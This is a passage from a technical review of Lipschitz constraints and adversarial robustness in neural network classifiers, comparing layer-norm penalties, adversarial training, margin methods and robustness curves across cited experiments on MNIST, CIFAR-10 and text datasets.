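ReLU(−k · ReLU(k·x)).

The inner ReLU outputs zero or a positive number. Multiplying by −k makes that zero or negative, so the outer ReLU always outputs zero. With k = 1000, the product of the layer norms is a million, but the output never changes. Nobody would use this network, but it proves that the true Lipschitz constant can be zero however large the layer norms are.

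Liang and Huang's second proposition assumes that images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, so that the balls of radius ε around them don't overlap. Some network then classifies every image correctly under every perturbation up to ε, and its global Lipschitz constant can be arbitrarily large. The network is steep only in regions that contain no images and that no allowed perturbation reaches. This result is stronger than the one rescaling gives, because their classifier outputs a single number and predicts the nearest label, so multiplying its output would change its predictions.

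Likewise, raising the slope of the earlier one-dimensional classifier from 1000 to a million would leave the inputs at −4 and 4 exactly as safe.

*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) measures how far global behaviour can differ from typical local behaviour. It predicts that in networks with normalisation layers, the worst ratio of output change to input change can grow exponentially with depth. When the weights were chosen layer by layer to produce this growth, one specially constructed pair of inputs roughly showed it. For pairs that differed by a little random noise, even the 95th-percentile ratio did not grow this way. However, an attacker doesn't pick perturbations at random. Szegedy and colleagues' digit classifier was far more accurate on images with heavy random noise than on images with tiny crafted changes. A low typical slope is therefore no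 evidence of robustness, because the relevant slope is the steepest one within the attacker's reach.

Even a large change in the scores may not change the predicted class. All the scores may rise and fall together, as with 100x and 99x + 1, or the logit margin may be large enough that the highest score stays highest.

Lipschitz methods rely on the same chain of reasoning in reverse. Small layer norms guarantee that scores change slowly if no other layer stretches its input, but robustness also requires a large enough logit margin. Liang and Huang's second proposition shows that a small global constant isn't necessary for robustness, and the rescaling argument shows that it isn't sufficient.

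### What a loose bound costs

Training can only penalise a bound that it can compute, and a loose bound causes a further problem. The ReLU network for |x| in the first section has a product bound of 2, although its true Lipschitz constant is 1. Huster and colleagues prove that no ReLU network for |x| has a product bound below 2 with the layers measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

Their theorem applies to the network's output along a straight line through the input space. The sizes of all the changes in slope, plus the steepness at the two far ends, can total at most 2k, where k is the product bound. For |x|, the slope changes once, from −1 to 1, which contributes 2, and each end contributes 1. The total is 4, so k is at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of ±1 and ten turns has a total of 22, so its product bound is at least 11, although its true Lipschitz constant is still 1. For a sine curve, which never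 stops turning, no finite product bound is enough.

A penalty on the product bound therefore discourages bends as well as steep slopes, and a ReLU network needs bends to fit a complicated function. Huster and colleagues saw signs of this on MNIST with a two-layer network of 500 hidden units. A mild penalty enlarged the certificates, but a stronger one lowered clean accuracy and eventually stopped improving the certificates, on both training and test images. Adding layers helped only a little. They conclude that networks trained this way underfit the data. A tighter bound, which considers both layers together and takes the worst case over all patterns of active ReLUs, gave better results and is exact for |x|.

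Béthune and colleagues quote a sentence from Huster and colleagues' paper, about the "representational limitations" of Lipschitz methods, as an example of a common misconception. The two papers conflict less than this suggests, because Huster and colleagues' theorem is about ReLU networks, while Béthune and colleagues use GroupSort. This activation sorts small groups of values instead of setting negative ones to zero. The larger of x and −x is |x|, so a GroupSort network can compute |x| with an ℓ∞ product bound of exactly 1.

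Huster and colleagues also agree that good Lipschitz classifiers exist. If training points with opposite labels are always more than c apart, they construct a function with constant 2/c that classifies every training point correctly under any perturbation shorter than c/2. The function has a cone of height 1 over each positive example, which falls to zero at distance c/2, and an upside-down cone at each negative example. Using the distance of 4.58 they measured on CIFAR-10, this function would be provably robust for 95% of the images at an ℓ2 radius of 2.29, about sixteen times the common budget of 36/255. But they expect it to do badly on new images because it only memorises the training set.

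### Layer norms after adversarial training

If robustness required small layer norms, adversarial training should produce them. Liang and Huang tested this on CIFAR-10 by training four convolutional architectures with three kinds of adversarial training, including TRADES, and computing the ℓ∞ norm of every convolutional and fully connected layer. For a convolution, this norm is the largest sum of absolute filter weights for any one output channel, so it is very fast to compute.

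The adversarially trained networks had layer norms similar to or larger than those of the ordinary networks. The difference was largest for the ResNet and the SENet, a residual network that also learns how much weight to give each channel. The adversarially trained versions of both had much higher robust accuracy than the ordinary versions. Penalising the norms directly did not reliably improve robustness.

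This is good evidence that networks can become robust without small weights, but weaker evidence about the Lipschitz constant, because standard versions of ResNet and SENet contain batch normalisation, which can cancel the effect of large weights. Liang and Huang also did not measure the global or local constants.

They suggest that norm penalties can backfire because a network with restricted weights may have to give up smoothness near the data to stay accurate. They illustrate the drawback of a global limit with the function 1/x between 0.5 and 1. Its slope reaches −4 there, so no 1-Lipschitz function can fit it well. That is a regression problem, and Béthune and colleagues point out that the difficulty largely disappears in classification. For example, the sign of 2/3 − x, a 1-Lipschitz function, correctly shows whether 1/x is greater than 1.5 everywhere in that interval.

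### Separated classes and measured smoothness

Liang and Huang's second proposition and Huster and colleagues' construction both assume that different classes are well separated. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption by finding each image's nearest neighbour with a different label, using the ℓ∞ distance.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Usual ℓ∞ budget |
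|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget, as the propositions require, though Yang and colleagues had to remove a few duplicated or very noisy training images from the last two datasets. The distances cover only the images in these datasets, and uncollected images could include closer pairs.

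Yang and colleagues then prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust to perturbations shorter than r. Their classifier scores each class by the distance from the image to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and predicts the class with the lowest score. An image's own class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. A perturbation shorter than r changes each score by less than 1, so the correct class still has the lowest score.

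The paper states this result for local Lipschitz constants, but the same bound holds far from the data, because the distance to a fixed set never changes by more than the distance moved. Like Leino and colleagues' theorem in the previous section, this shows that a robust classifier need not be steep anywhere. However, building this classifier would require knowing every member of each class, including images not yet seen.

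Yang and colleagues measured the local Lipschitz constants that real training produces. For each test image, they searched within the perturbation budget for the largest ratio of output change to input change, then averaged these ratios. The table shows results for some of their CIFAR-10 networks, tested with ten-step projected gradient descent, a fairly weak attack. In TRADES, β controls how strongly training favours smoothness.

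| Training | Average local constant | Clean accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 425.7 | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| Local linearity penalty | 94.7 | 91.4% | 22.1% |
| Gradient penalty | 28.5 | 80.7% | 21.3% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.0 | 85.0% | 43.7% |
| Adversarial | 26.2 | 83.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 84.5% | 48.6% |

The most robust networks are also among the smoothest, which supports the importance of local smoothness. But TRADES with β = 1 classified twice as many images correctly under attack as the gradient penalty did, with almost the same local Lipschitz constant. Its clean accuracy was only four points higher, too little to explain the gap. The local linearity penalty produced a local constant more than three times as large as the gradient penalty's, with about the same robust accuracy. So even a local constant doesn't determine robustness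 by itself. It leaves out the logit margin and includes changes in the scores that don't bring any rival class closer.

Too much smoothness can also reduce robustness. In the smaller of Yang and colleagues' two MNIST networks, raising β from 1 to 6 cut the local Lipschitz constant from 9.7 to 2.9, but robust accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Robustness on training images also often fails to carry over to new ones. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of its training images correctly under attack, but 43.5% of test images. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training. With TRADES at β = 6, robust test accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3% and the local Lipschitz constant fell from 13.1 to 8.1, but with adversarial training the constant rose from 26.2 to 31.6 and robust accuracy hardly changed.

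### Penalised text classifiers

*Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) directly tests what happens when training lowers the Lipschitz constant of a text classifier. It measures perturbations by the number of characters an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces, and derives a bound G on how much one such edit can change the logit margin, the gap between two class scores. Dividing the margin by G and rounding down gives the certified number of edits.

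The networks had one convolutional layer and were trained on SST-2, a set of short texts labelled as positive or negative. One group had a penalty on G, with strength λ. Another network divided each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant, which keeps G at 1. The table gives the results when the networks' internal vectors are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Training | G | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
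|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2,850 | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.001 | 65 | 80.8% | 0.0% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.01 | 1.4 | 60.1% | 1.7% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.0 | 56.2% | 55.7% |
| Every layer 1-Lipschitz | 1.0 | 62.8% | 7.3% |

The weakest penalty made G 44 times smaller, but no text received a certificate. The strongest penalty seems to have the best certified robust accuracy, but a classifier that gives every text the same label scores 55.7% on this dataset. No edit can change such a classifier's prediction, so its certificates are valid but useless.

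The rescaling argument suggests why the penalty works so badly. A network can lower G by shrinking all its scores, but this also shrinks the logit margins and leaves the certificates unchanged. The rows for λ = 0.01 and for 1-Lipschitz layers fit this explanation. The two networks have similar constants and clean accuracies, but the 1-Lipschitz network has over four times as many certified texts, so more of its logit margins must have been large enough relative to G.

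Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that building the limit into the network is better, because it gives usable certificates without tuning λ. The evidence is limited, because they tested no values of λ between 0.01 and 0.1, where a useful compromise might lie, and they trained the 1-Lipschitz network with a different learning-rate schedule. That network also performed poorly, with clean accuracy more than 26 points below that of the unpenalised network. With the other two norms they tried, the penalised networks likewise had either almost no certified robustness or clean accuracy close to that of a constant classifier.

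### Adversarial training as a local norm penalty

Defenders of Lipschitz control can accept most of this and still argue that steepness near the data makes networks vulnerable. Their best evidence is that adversarial training reduces local steepness even though its objective does not include a Lipschitz constant.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove a version of this. Inside one linear region of a ReLU network, a perturbation δ changes the logits by exactly J·δ, where J is the Jacobian. An attacker with budget ε who wants to change the logits as much as possible can therefore change them by

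largest ‖J·δ‖ = ε · ‖J‖.

Training the network to resist that attacker is the same as penalising the norm of J at each training image. This penalty depends on the data because J varies by region, whereas a penalty on weight matrices is the same everywhere.

The equivalence is exact only if the whole perturbation budget fits inside one linear region, the attack's step size tends to infinity, and the attacker maximises the total change in the logits. Ordinary adversarial training usually maximises cross-entropy instead, which depends on the correct label and so favours changes that raise a rival class's predicted probability. Roth and colleagues found that the first condition can be relaxed in practice, because adversarial training makes the network nearly linear over the whole budget used in training.

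Roth and colleagues compared four ways of training a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. A penalty on the Jacobian norm at the data gave the same robustness as adversarial training. A penalty on the spectral norms of the weight matrices had almost no effect on the Jacobian and added little robustness over standard training. They set the strength of both penalties to match the clean accuracy of adversarial training, so the weight penalty's small effect was not simply due to a weak setting.

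They explain the difference with an ideal robust classifier, which is almost constant around each class and changes abruptly in the empty space between classes. A global penalty acts mostly on those harmless changes, while a local penalty acts around the images. Consistent with this, adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty both made the network's linear regions larger around test images, but not around random points in the input space.

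Batch normalisation may also explain the weak result for the global penalty. The networks used it, and it may have cancelled the penalty, as in Tsuzuku and colleagues' comparison on house numbers. Results look better when a method controls the global bound properly. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two fully connected CIFAR-10 networks with similar clean accuracy, one with constrained weights. Fooling the constrained network took larger ℓ2 perturbations, but the two networks also used different optimisers, which may account for some of the difference.

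Interpreting a margin also requires some control of steepness. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) studies networks that turn an image into a vector and choose the class whose stored example vector is nearest. The distance from the image's vector to the boundary is easy to calculate. But if nothing limits how much the network stretches distances, a tiny change to the image can move its vector arbitrarily far, so a large margin between vectors guarantees nothing about how far the image itself is from the boundary. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) similarly points out that an image can have a large logit margin and a tiny loss even when the logits change sharply for nearby images.

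### Tighter bounds on the same network

Local constants can also improve the certificates of a network that has already been trained. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* tests this on an MNIST network with three hidden layers, trained with a penalty on its Jacobian. The product bound for this network is 236.4. Because a local bound is valid only within its neighbourhood, the paper calculates bounds for eight neighbourhood sizes, from 1/256 to 1/2. The resulting certified radii averaged 6.14 times those from the product bound.

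The same experiment compares this network with an ordinary one of the same design. Both classified at least 98% of the test images correctly. At all eight sizes, the penalised network had smaller local bounds on average over 20 images, and an attack on the test set succeeded less often. Smoothness and robustness went together in these two networks, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the local constant from that of anything else the penalty changed.

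The increase in certified radius came from analysing one network more accurately, so the decision boundary didn't move and no image became harder to attack. Brau and colleagues therefore argue that a better estimate of the Lipschitz constant is not enough, and that training has to push the boundary away from the data.

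## How the comparison changes with the perturbation budget

Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly with an input margin greater than ε. Its curve against ε starts at the clean accuracy and never rises. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed replacing single scores with such curves. If two networks' curves cross, which one is more robust depends on the budget.

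Lipschitz control could therefore beat standard training against small perturbations and lose to it against large ones.

### An example with ten inputs

Suppose a network with standard training classifies ten inputs correctly. Six have an input margin of 0.1 and four have a margin of 1.0. A Lipschitz-limited network misclassifies one of the ten and has a margin of 0.4 on the other nine.

| Budget | Standard training | Lipschitz-limited |
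|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 0% | 0% |

The accuracy curves cross at perturbation budgets of 0.1 and 0.4, and the Lipschitz-limited network is ahead between them. It protects more inputs, but the four most robust inputs under standard training withstand larger perturbations than any of its inputs do. At 1.2 both networks have zero accuracy, so results at that budget can't be used to compare them.

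Which network looks more robust overall depends on the summary statistic. The area under the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget equals the mean input margin, if errors count as zero. This mean is 0.46 for standard training and 0.36 for the Lipschitz-limited network, but the median margin is 0.1 for standard training and 0.4 for the Lipschitz-limited network.

The reversal at 0.6 can happen in practice only if standard training leaves many inputs with large margins. It usually doesn't on CIFAR-10, where the standard network that Finlay and colleagues trained classified no images correctly at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The reversal is more plausible on MNIST, where a standard network in Fazlyab and colleagues' comparison kept 45.4% accuracy at a budget of 1.58, although the methods that combine a margin with Lipschitz control did considerably better.

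### Crossings between trained networks

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) measures robustness curves for small convolutional networks trained by other researchers. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results under ℓ∞ projected gradient descent attacks, with errors converted to accuracies. "Robust loss" is Wong and Kolter's method, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The last two columns show results for two versions of Croce and colleagues' linear-region method, one combined with adversarial training and one designed for several norms at once.

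| Budget | Standard | Adversarial | Robust loss | Linear regions, adversarial | Linear regions, several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40% | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 1% | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Of the four defences in the table, adversarial training is the best at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. All four beat standard training at every budget, but none of them is a Lipschitz penalty.

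Risse and colleagues also prove that there is no limit to how many times such reversals can occur. Given any two disjoint sets of budgets, one can construct a dataset and two classifiers so that the first is more robust at every budget in one set and the second is more robust at every budget in the other. Of the 22 papers on adversarial robustness they examined from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results at only one budget.

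Two classifiers' curves may cross in one norm but not in another. For a linear classifier, switching from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ multiplies every input margin by the same factor, so its curve keeps the same shape. But the factor depends on the classifier's weights, so the switch can rescale the two curves by different amounts and create or remove a crossing.

Training for a particular budget can also change the shape of the curve near that budget. On MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, the curves for the linear-region method with adversarial training change slope at about 0.1, the budget used in training. Risse and colleagues suspect that training pushed the decision boundary only just past that distance, which would give a good score at 0.1 but little protection against larger perturbations.

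### Layer-norm control at 1/255

The clearest case of norm control doing worse than standard training is an experiment by Liang and Huang, who trained four CIFAR-10 networks with three kinds of control. The first was ordinary weight decay. The second was singular-value clipping, which lowers any singular value of a layer above a chosen ceiling. The third was their own method, norm decay, which penalises either the ℓ1 or the ℓ∞ norm of each layer. They tried four strengths of weight decay, clipping and each version of norm decay, for 16 settings per network.

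The table gives empirical robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. The last four columns show the strongest setting of each method.

| Network | No control | Best of 16 settings | Weight decay | Clipping at 0.5 | ℓ1 norm decay | ℓ∞ norm decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2% | 62.5% | 56.3% | 48.8% | 56.5% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0% | 43.2% | 28.2% | 35.2% | 24.5% | 20.0% |
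| SENet-18 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 23.5% | 30.5% | 33.6% | 28.6% |
| RegNetX | 34.8% | 34.3% | 23.7% | 27.7% | 29.2% | 23.2% |

Moderate control of the Lipschitz constant sometimes helped. The best ResNet-18 result, 43.2%, came from clipping at 1.5. But the strongest setting was worse than no control in all 16 cases, and on RegNetX every setting was worse. Across the four networks, 22 of the 64 settings improved on no control. Only three of those improvements exceeded three percentage points, all on the ResNet. The smaller ones may be due to chance, since there is only one result per setting.

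The strongest ℓ∞ norm decay lowered the ResNet's robust accuracy by 17 points but barely changed its clean accuracy, which was 93.0% compared with 93.2% without control. Many images that the network still classified correctly were now within 1/255 of the decision boundary.

This differs from the ten-input example because the damage appears at a very small budget. Whether a setting helps or harms depends on the strength of the control. The experiment also controls layer norms, but doing so does not necessarily control the Lipschitz constant in networks with batch normalisation.

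Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, describe one way that a penalty on weights can reduce robustness. They used group lasso, which penalises the sum of the lengths of a weight matrix's rows. This shrinks the weights overall, making the network less steep, but it also drives many rows towards zero and leaves a few dominant ones. An attacker can then target the few directions those rows amplify. As they strengthened the penalty, this vulnerability eventually outweighed the benefit of smaller weights, and robustness fell. This mechanism can't fully explain Liang and Huang's results, though, because ℓ∞ norm decay shrinks the largest row of each layer.

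### The floor at 4/255 and 8/255

Liang and Huang chose 1/255 because all their norm-controlled networks had "basically zero" robust accuracy at the more usual budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. They conclude that these methods can't improve robustness against large attacks. That is fair in that none of the networks would be useful at those budgets. But the scores can't be used to rank the networks, or in particular to show that norm control is worse than standard training there, because no network can score lower than one with zero robust accuracy.

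This is a floor effect, and it is common in tests of networks that had no adversarial training. Barsbey and colleagues avoid it by testing such networks at budgets of 2/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.125 in ℓ2, a quarter of the usual values, so that differences are visible.

Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit keep some accuracy at 8/255, where an ordinary network would typically score zero. Liang and Huang ran AutoAttack on a published network with orthogonal convolutions, and it kept 8.4% accuracy at that budget. BRONet-L, the larger of the 1-Lipschitz networks from the first section, kept 21.0%. Both figures are far below the 59.5% that the best defences had reached when Liang and Huang wrote, and the orthogonal network's clean accuracy was only 72.2%. Liang and Huang point out that the orthogonal network's architecture also differs from an ordinary one, so the Lipschitz limit may not explain all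 of its advantage.

### The radius that training demands

Lipschitz-margin training (LMT) adds √2·L·c to the logit of every wrong class. Ono, Takahashi and Kakizaki (2018), in *Lightweight Lipschitz Margin Training for Certified Defense against Adversarial Examples*, found that it also has trouble at large ε, over-regularising on MNIST once the ℓ2 radius reaches 0.5. Their ε is the target radius c used in training, not the budget of an attack on the finished network.

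The network trained with Lipschitz-margin training (LMT) did well with a target perturbation of 0.2, but with a target of 0.5 it could not classify the digits at all. A network that fails this way does worse than a network with standard training even on clean images, so the failure is not specific to large perturbations.

The remedy is to add √2·L·c only to the highest-scoring wrong class. If the correct class beats that one by enough, it beats all the others by enough too. This change weakens the pressure on the Lipschitz constant L. Suppose that at the start of training there are ten classes with equal logits, and the addition is 1. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the addition equals the total softmax probability of the classes that receive it. That probability is 0.96 for the nine wrong classes in LMT, but 0.23 when only one class receives the addition, so the loss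 penalises L only about a quarter as strongly.

With a target of 1.0 on MNIST, the lighter version reached the required average margin by the fifth epoch, while LMT took about 35 epochs. At the larger targets of 2.0 and 10, the lighter version's networks also did not reach the robustness they were trained to reach.

On photographs of house numbers, the cost to clean accuracy was large for LMT and small for the lighter version.

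| Training | Clean accuracy, target 0.2 | Clean accuracy, target 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| LMT | 78.5% | 70.0% |
| Lighter version | 93.6% | 91.2% |

A network without robust training scored 97.5%. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the lighter version was more accurate up to an ℓ2 perturbation of about 0.7, and LMT, which is more heavily regularised, was slightly more accurate beyond that.

LMT can exceed the threshold of 0.5, since Tsuzuku and colleagues reported a median certified radius of 1.02 on MNIST. They used a small convolutional network, while Ono and colleagues used four fully connected layers with 100 units in each hidden layer, so the architecture or training details must matter a great deal. The two papers agree better on house numbers, where Tsuzuku and colleagues' accuracy had already fallen to 86% at a target of 0.1.

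### Stronger penalties and larger budgets

Finlay and colleagues mention crossing curves in their paper on generalisation, where they compare their network with one by Haifeng Qian and Mark Wegman rather than with standard training. Qian and Wegman's method also limits the Lipschitz constant, by preventing layers from increasing the distance between inputs. Their network had an error of 22.8% on clean images and 79.6% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. Finlay and colleagues' network had an error of about 5% on clean images, 23% at 0.25 and around 90% at 1.5. It therefore did better at budgets below 0.25 and worse at 1.5, so the curves must cross in between. Again, the network that gave up more clean accuracy did better at the large budget.

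In the same paper, Finlay and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks with a Lipschitz penalty and a penalty on the average gradient, changing only the weight on the Lipschitz penalty. Raising that weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered the largest Jacobian norm on the test images from 8.93 to 4.87.

| Budget | Accuracy, weight 0.1 | Accuracy, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| ℓ2, 0.1 | 89.7% | 89.1% |
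| ℓ2, 100/255 | 62.8% | 63.9% |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | 8.8% | 15.6% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8.4% | 6.3% |

In ℓ2, the stronger penalty slightly reduced accuracy at the smallest budget and improved it most at the largest. In ℓ∞, it did slightly worse at the only budget tested. The attacks differ between rows, so the rows don't form a single curve of accuracy against budget, but each row compares the two networks under the same attack.

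There is a theoretical reason to expect this pattern in ℓ2. Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2018), in *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, consider a classifier with a single score f(x) and labels y of +1 or −1. They use a norm ‖f‖ that measures the complexity of the whole function and is never smaller than its Lipschitz constant. For any γ > 0, with high probability over a training set of n examples,

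robust error at ε ≤ (share of training examples with y·f(x) < γ + 2ε‖f‖) + (a term proportional to ‖f‖/(γ√n)),

apart from logarithmic factors. With a lot of data the second term is small and γ can be small too. Dividing the condition in the first term by ‖f‖ leaves the share of examples whose normalised margin, y·f(x)/‖f‖, is below about 2ε. A small budget thus depends on how many examples have tiny normalised margins, and a large budget on how many have moderate ones.

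Bietti and colleagues plotted the distribution of these margins for networks trained with a penalty on the largest gradient. The fewest examples fell below small thresholds with a weak penalty and below large thresholds with a strong one. Robust accuracy on test images followed the same pattern, so the best penalty strength rose with the perturbation budget.

Their experiments also come close to testing the different kinds of Lipschitz control directly. They trained an 11-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10, varied the strength of each method, and attacked the resulting networks with 40 steps of projected gradient descent at several ℓ2 budgets. Limiting the layers' spectral norms did not produce robust networks on its own, but it helped when combined with adversarial training. Penalties on the gradient of the loss worked well at low strengths and for small budgets. With stronger regularisation,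 adversarial training worked better, because the gradient no longer predicts what happens farther from the image. Penalising the largest output change that an attack could find within a fixed distance helped against large perturbations.

The weak result for spectral norms cannot be due to batch normalisation cancelling the effect of the penalty, because these networks, unlike those of Tsuzuku and colleagues and Roth and colleagues, did not use it.

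### Prototype classifiers with and without a Lipschitz loss

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports accuracy over many ℓ∞ budgets, up to 0.4 on MNIST and 17/255 on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (photographs in ten easily distinguished classes). Its Lipschitz loss adds random noise to each training image and penalises the network if its output vector moves more than 0.032 times as far as the image did. The trained network is then fixed, and one of three classifiers uses its output vectors: a linear layer, a support vector machine, or GLVQ, which picks the class with the nearest prototype.

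On MNIST, the Lipschitz loss still helps at large budgets. At a budget of 0.2, GLVQ with the Lipschitz loss kept 52.9% accuracy under projected gradient descent, while all three classifiers without it fell to about zero. The loss also raised the average ℓ2 perturbation that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed, from 0.91 to 1.79 for the linear layer and from 1.57 to 2.93 for GLVQ.

A reversal might appear on the colour images, but the paper describes those results in two incompatible ways. According to its results section, the Lipschitz loss clearly helped the linear layer and the support vector machine at small budgets on both datasets, and the advantage shrank as the budget grew. The discussion section says that on CIFAR-10 these two classifiers did not outperform their counterparts without the loss, and that on Imagenette the Lipschitz versions were marginally worse against stronger attacks.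 The second description comes closest to the claim that Lipschitz control does harm at large budgets, but the reported difference is marginal.

The paper also reports that GLVQ trained without the Lipschitz loss overtook the linear layer and the support vector machine trained with that loss, at larger budgets on Imagenette and under a one-step attack on CIFAR-10. This comparison provides little evidence about Lipschitz control because the classification rule changes as well as the loss.

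At the end of training on CIFAR-10, 95% of the sampled pairs violated the constraint, and the average stretch was 0.081, two and a half times the target. Random noise also rarely points in the steepest direction near an image. The attacks used only one random start each and did not include AutoAttack, so a stronger test could change the curves.

### Large budgets on MNIST

MNIST is the best dataset for checking whether the ranking of the two methods reverses as the budget changes, because standard networks keep some accuracy on it at fairly large ℓ2 budgets. The available results mostly favour Lipschitz control.

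Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, penalised the spectral norms of a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units. They searched for the smallest successful ℓ2 perturbation of each of 1,000 test images. The penalty increased the average size of these perturbations but slightly reduced clean accuracy. It worked better when it left out the last layer. On a toy problem with four data points, penalising every layer mostly shrank the last one and hardly moved the boundary, as expected from the rescaling argument in the previous section. However, we can't tell from an average whether the curves cross, as the ten-input example illustrates.

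*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* compared networks at several perturbation budgets and found that the one trained with a Jacobian penalty was more robust at every budget, but the largest ℓ2 budget was only 0.5.

Two other comparisons test larger perturbation budgets but add a margin requirement or a different architecture. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, limited the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of their MNIST networks to 1,000 and used a hinge loss that demanded a logit margin of 100 or 300. They could not match these networks' accuracy at large ℓ∞ budgets by adversarially training the same architecture, though they expected adversarial training to work better with a larger network. A limit of 1,000 would look very loose by itself, but it was useful because the loss demanded margins on the same scale.

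*Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) reports results for equilibrium networks, which compute their output by solving an equation instead of passing the input through a fixed stack of layers. On MNIST with a perturbation of size 5, equilibrium networks with a Lipschitz bound had an error of around 15%, while the other networks compared, including one trained with LMT, had errors of 50–60%. These results call for caution because, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, some MNIST digits are within an ℓ2 distance of 5 of a digit from another class, so no classifier should keep every label fixed under perturbations that large.

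### Evidence for a reversal against standard training

Tsuzuku and colleagues' experiment on house numbers comes closest to the pattern in the ten-input example. Their spectral-norm penalty was 1.3 points ahead of ordinary weight decay at an ℓ2 budget of 0.2, but 0.6 points behind at both 0.5 and 1.0. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and at 1.0 both networks scored below 2.1%, close to zero.

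There is therefore little support for a general rule that Lipschitz control helps at small budgets and does worse than standard training at large ones. In ℓ2, gradient penalties clearly help at small budgets, and stronger penalties tend to suit larger budgets. In ℓ∞, Liang and Huang found that strong control of layer norms did substantial harm at the small budget of 1/255. At 4/255 and above, their networks' robust accuracy was too close to zero to compare.

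No experiment here compares Lipschitz control alone, direct margin maximisation and standard training on the same network. Risse and colleagues plot curves for margin methods but not for Lipschitz penalties. Bietti and colleagues include Lipschitz penalties, but none of their methods measures the distance to the boundary. A fair test of the reversal would also need budgets small enough that the standard network still classifies a good share of images correctly, which on CIFAR-10 means about 1/255 in ℓ∞ or about 0.1 in ℓ2.

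## How tight the limit should be, and what the loss function does

Rescaling a network after training doesn't move its decision boundary, but training it under a low Lipschitz limit can produce a different boundary, because the one that minimises cross-entropy may depend on how large the scores can get.

### Cross-entropy with small scores

Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and the network gives each input a single score f(x). Cross-entropy with temperature T is then

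log(1 + exp(−y·f(x)/T)).

At T = 1 the loss is 0.69 for a score of zero, 0.31 for a correct score of 1 and 0.007 for a correct score of 5. An unconstrained network can keep lowering the loss long after its predictions have stopped changing. When Béthune and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network on MNIST, the spectral norm of its weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs, while validation accuracy stayed around 99%.

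A 1-Lipschitz network can't bring its loss close to zero on every training image. The two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are about 2.75 apart, so the network's scores for them can differ by at most that much. Even if it classifies both correctly, its average loss on the pair is at least 0.23, the same as if it gave each correct label a probability of 80%.

The limit also changes which examples matter most. An example's influence on the gradient is proportional to the probability the network gives the wrong class. If the network classifies two examples correctly with scores of 5 and 10, the first has about 150 times the influence of the second. If a tight limit shrinks those scores to 0.05 and 0.1, both probabilities are close to one half and the examples count almost equally. Training then gains almost as much from moving the boundary away from an example that is already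 safe as from correcting an error.

Since doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving the limit, a Lipschitz limit of 1 can be tight or loose.

Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti, in *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing*, prove that a classifier needs a minimum Lipschitz constant to reach any given average loss, and that this minimum depends only on the loss function and the data. They illustrate this with points on a chessboard, where the classifier's confidence rises with the Lipschitz limit and then levels off. They call this a trade-off between robustness and performance, but they measure performance by the loss, which can be high even for a classifier that makes no mistakes.

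### A linear classifier under a tight or loose limit

A linear classifier shows how the limit moves the boundary. Let f(x) = w·x, whose Lipschitz constant is the length of w. For a training example x with label y = ±1, let z = y·x. The example's input margin is w·z/‖w‖, which is negative if the classifier gets the example wrong. If some direction of w classifies every example correctly, the loss falls as w gets longer in that direction. The limit therefore sets the length of w, and training determines only its direction.

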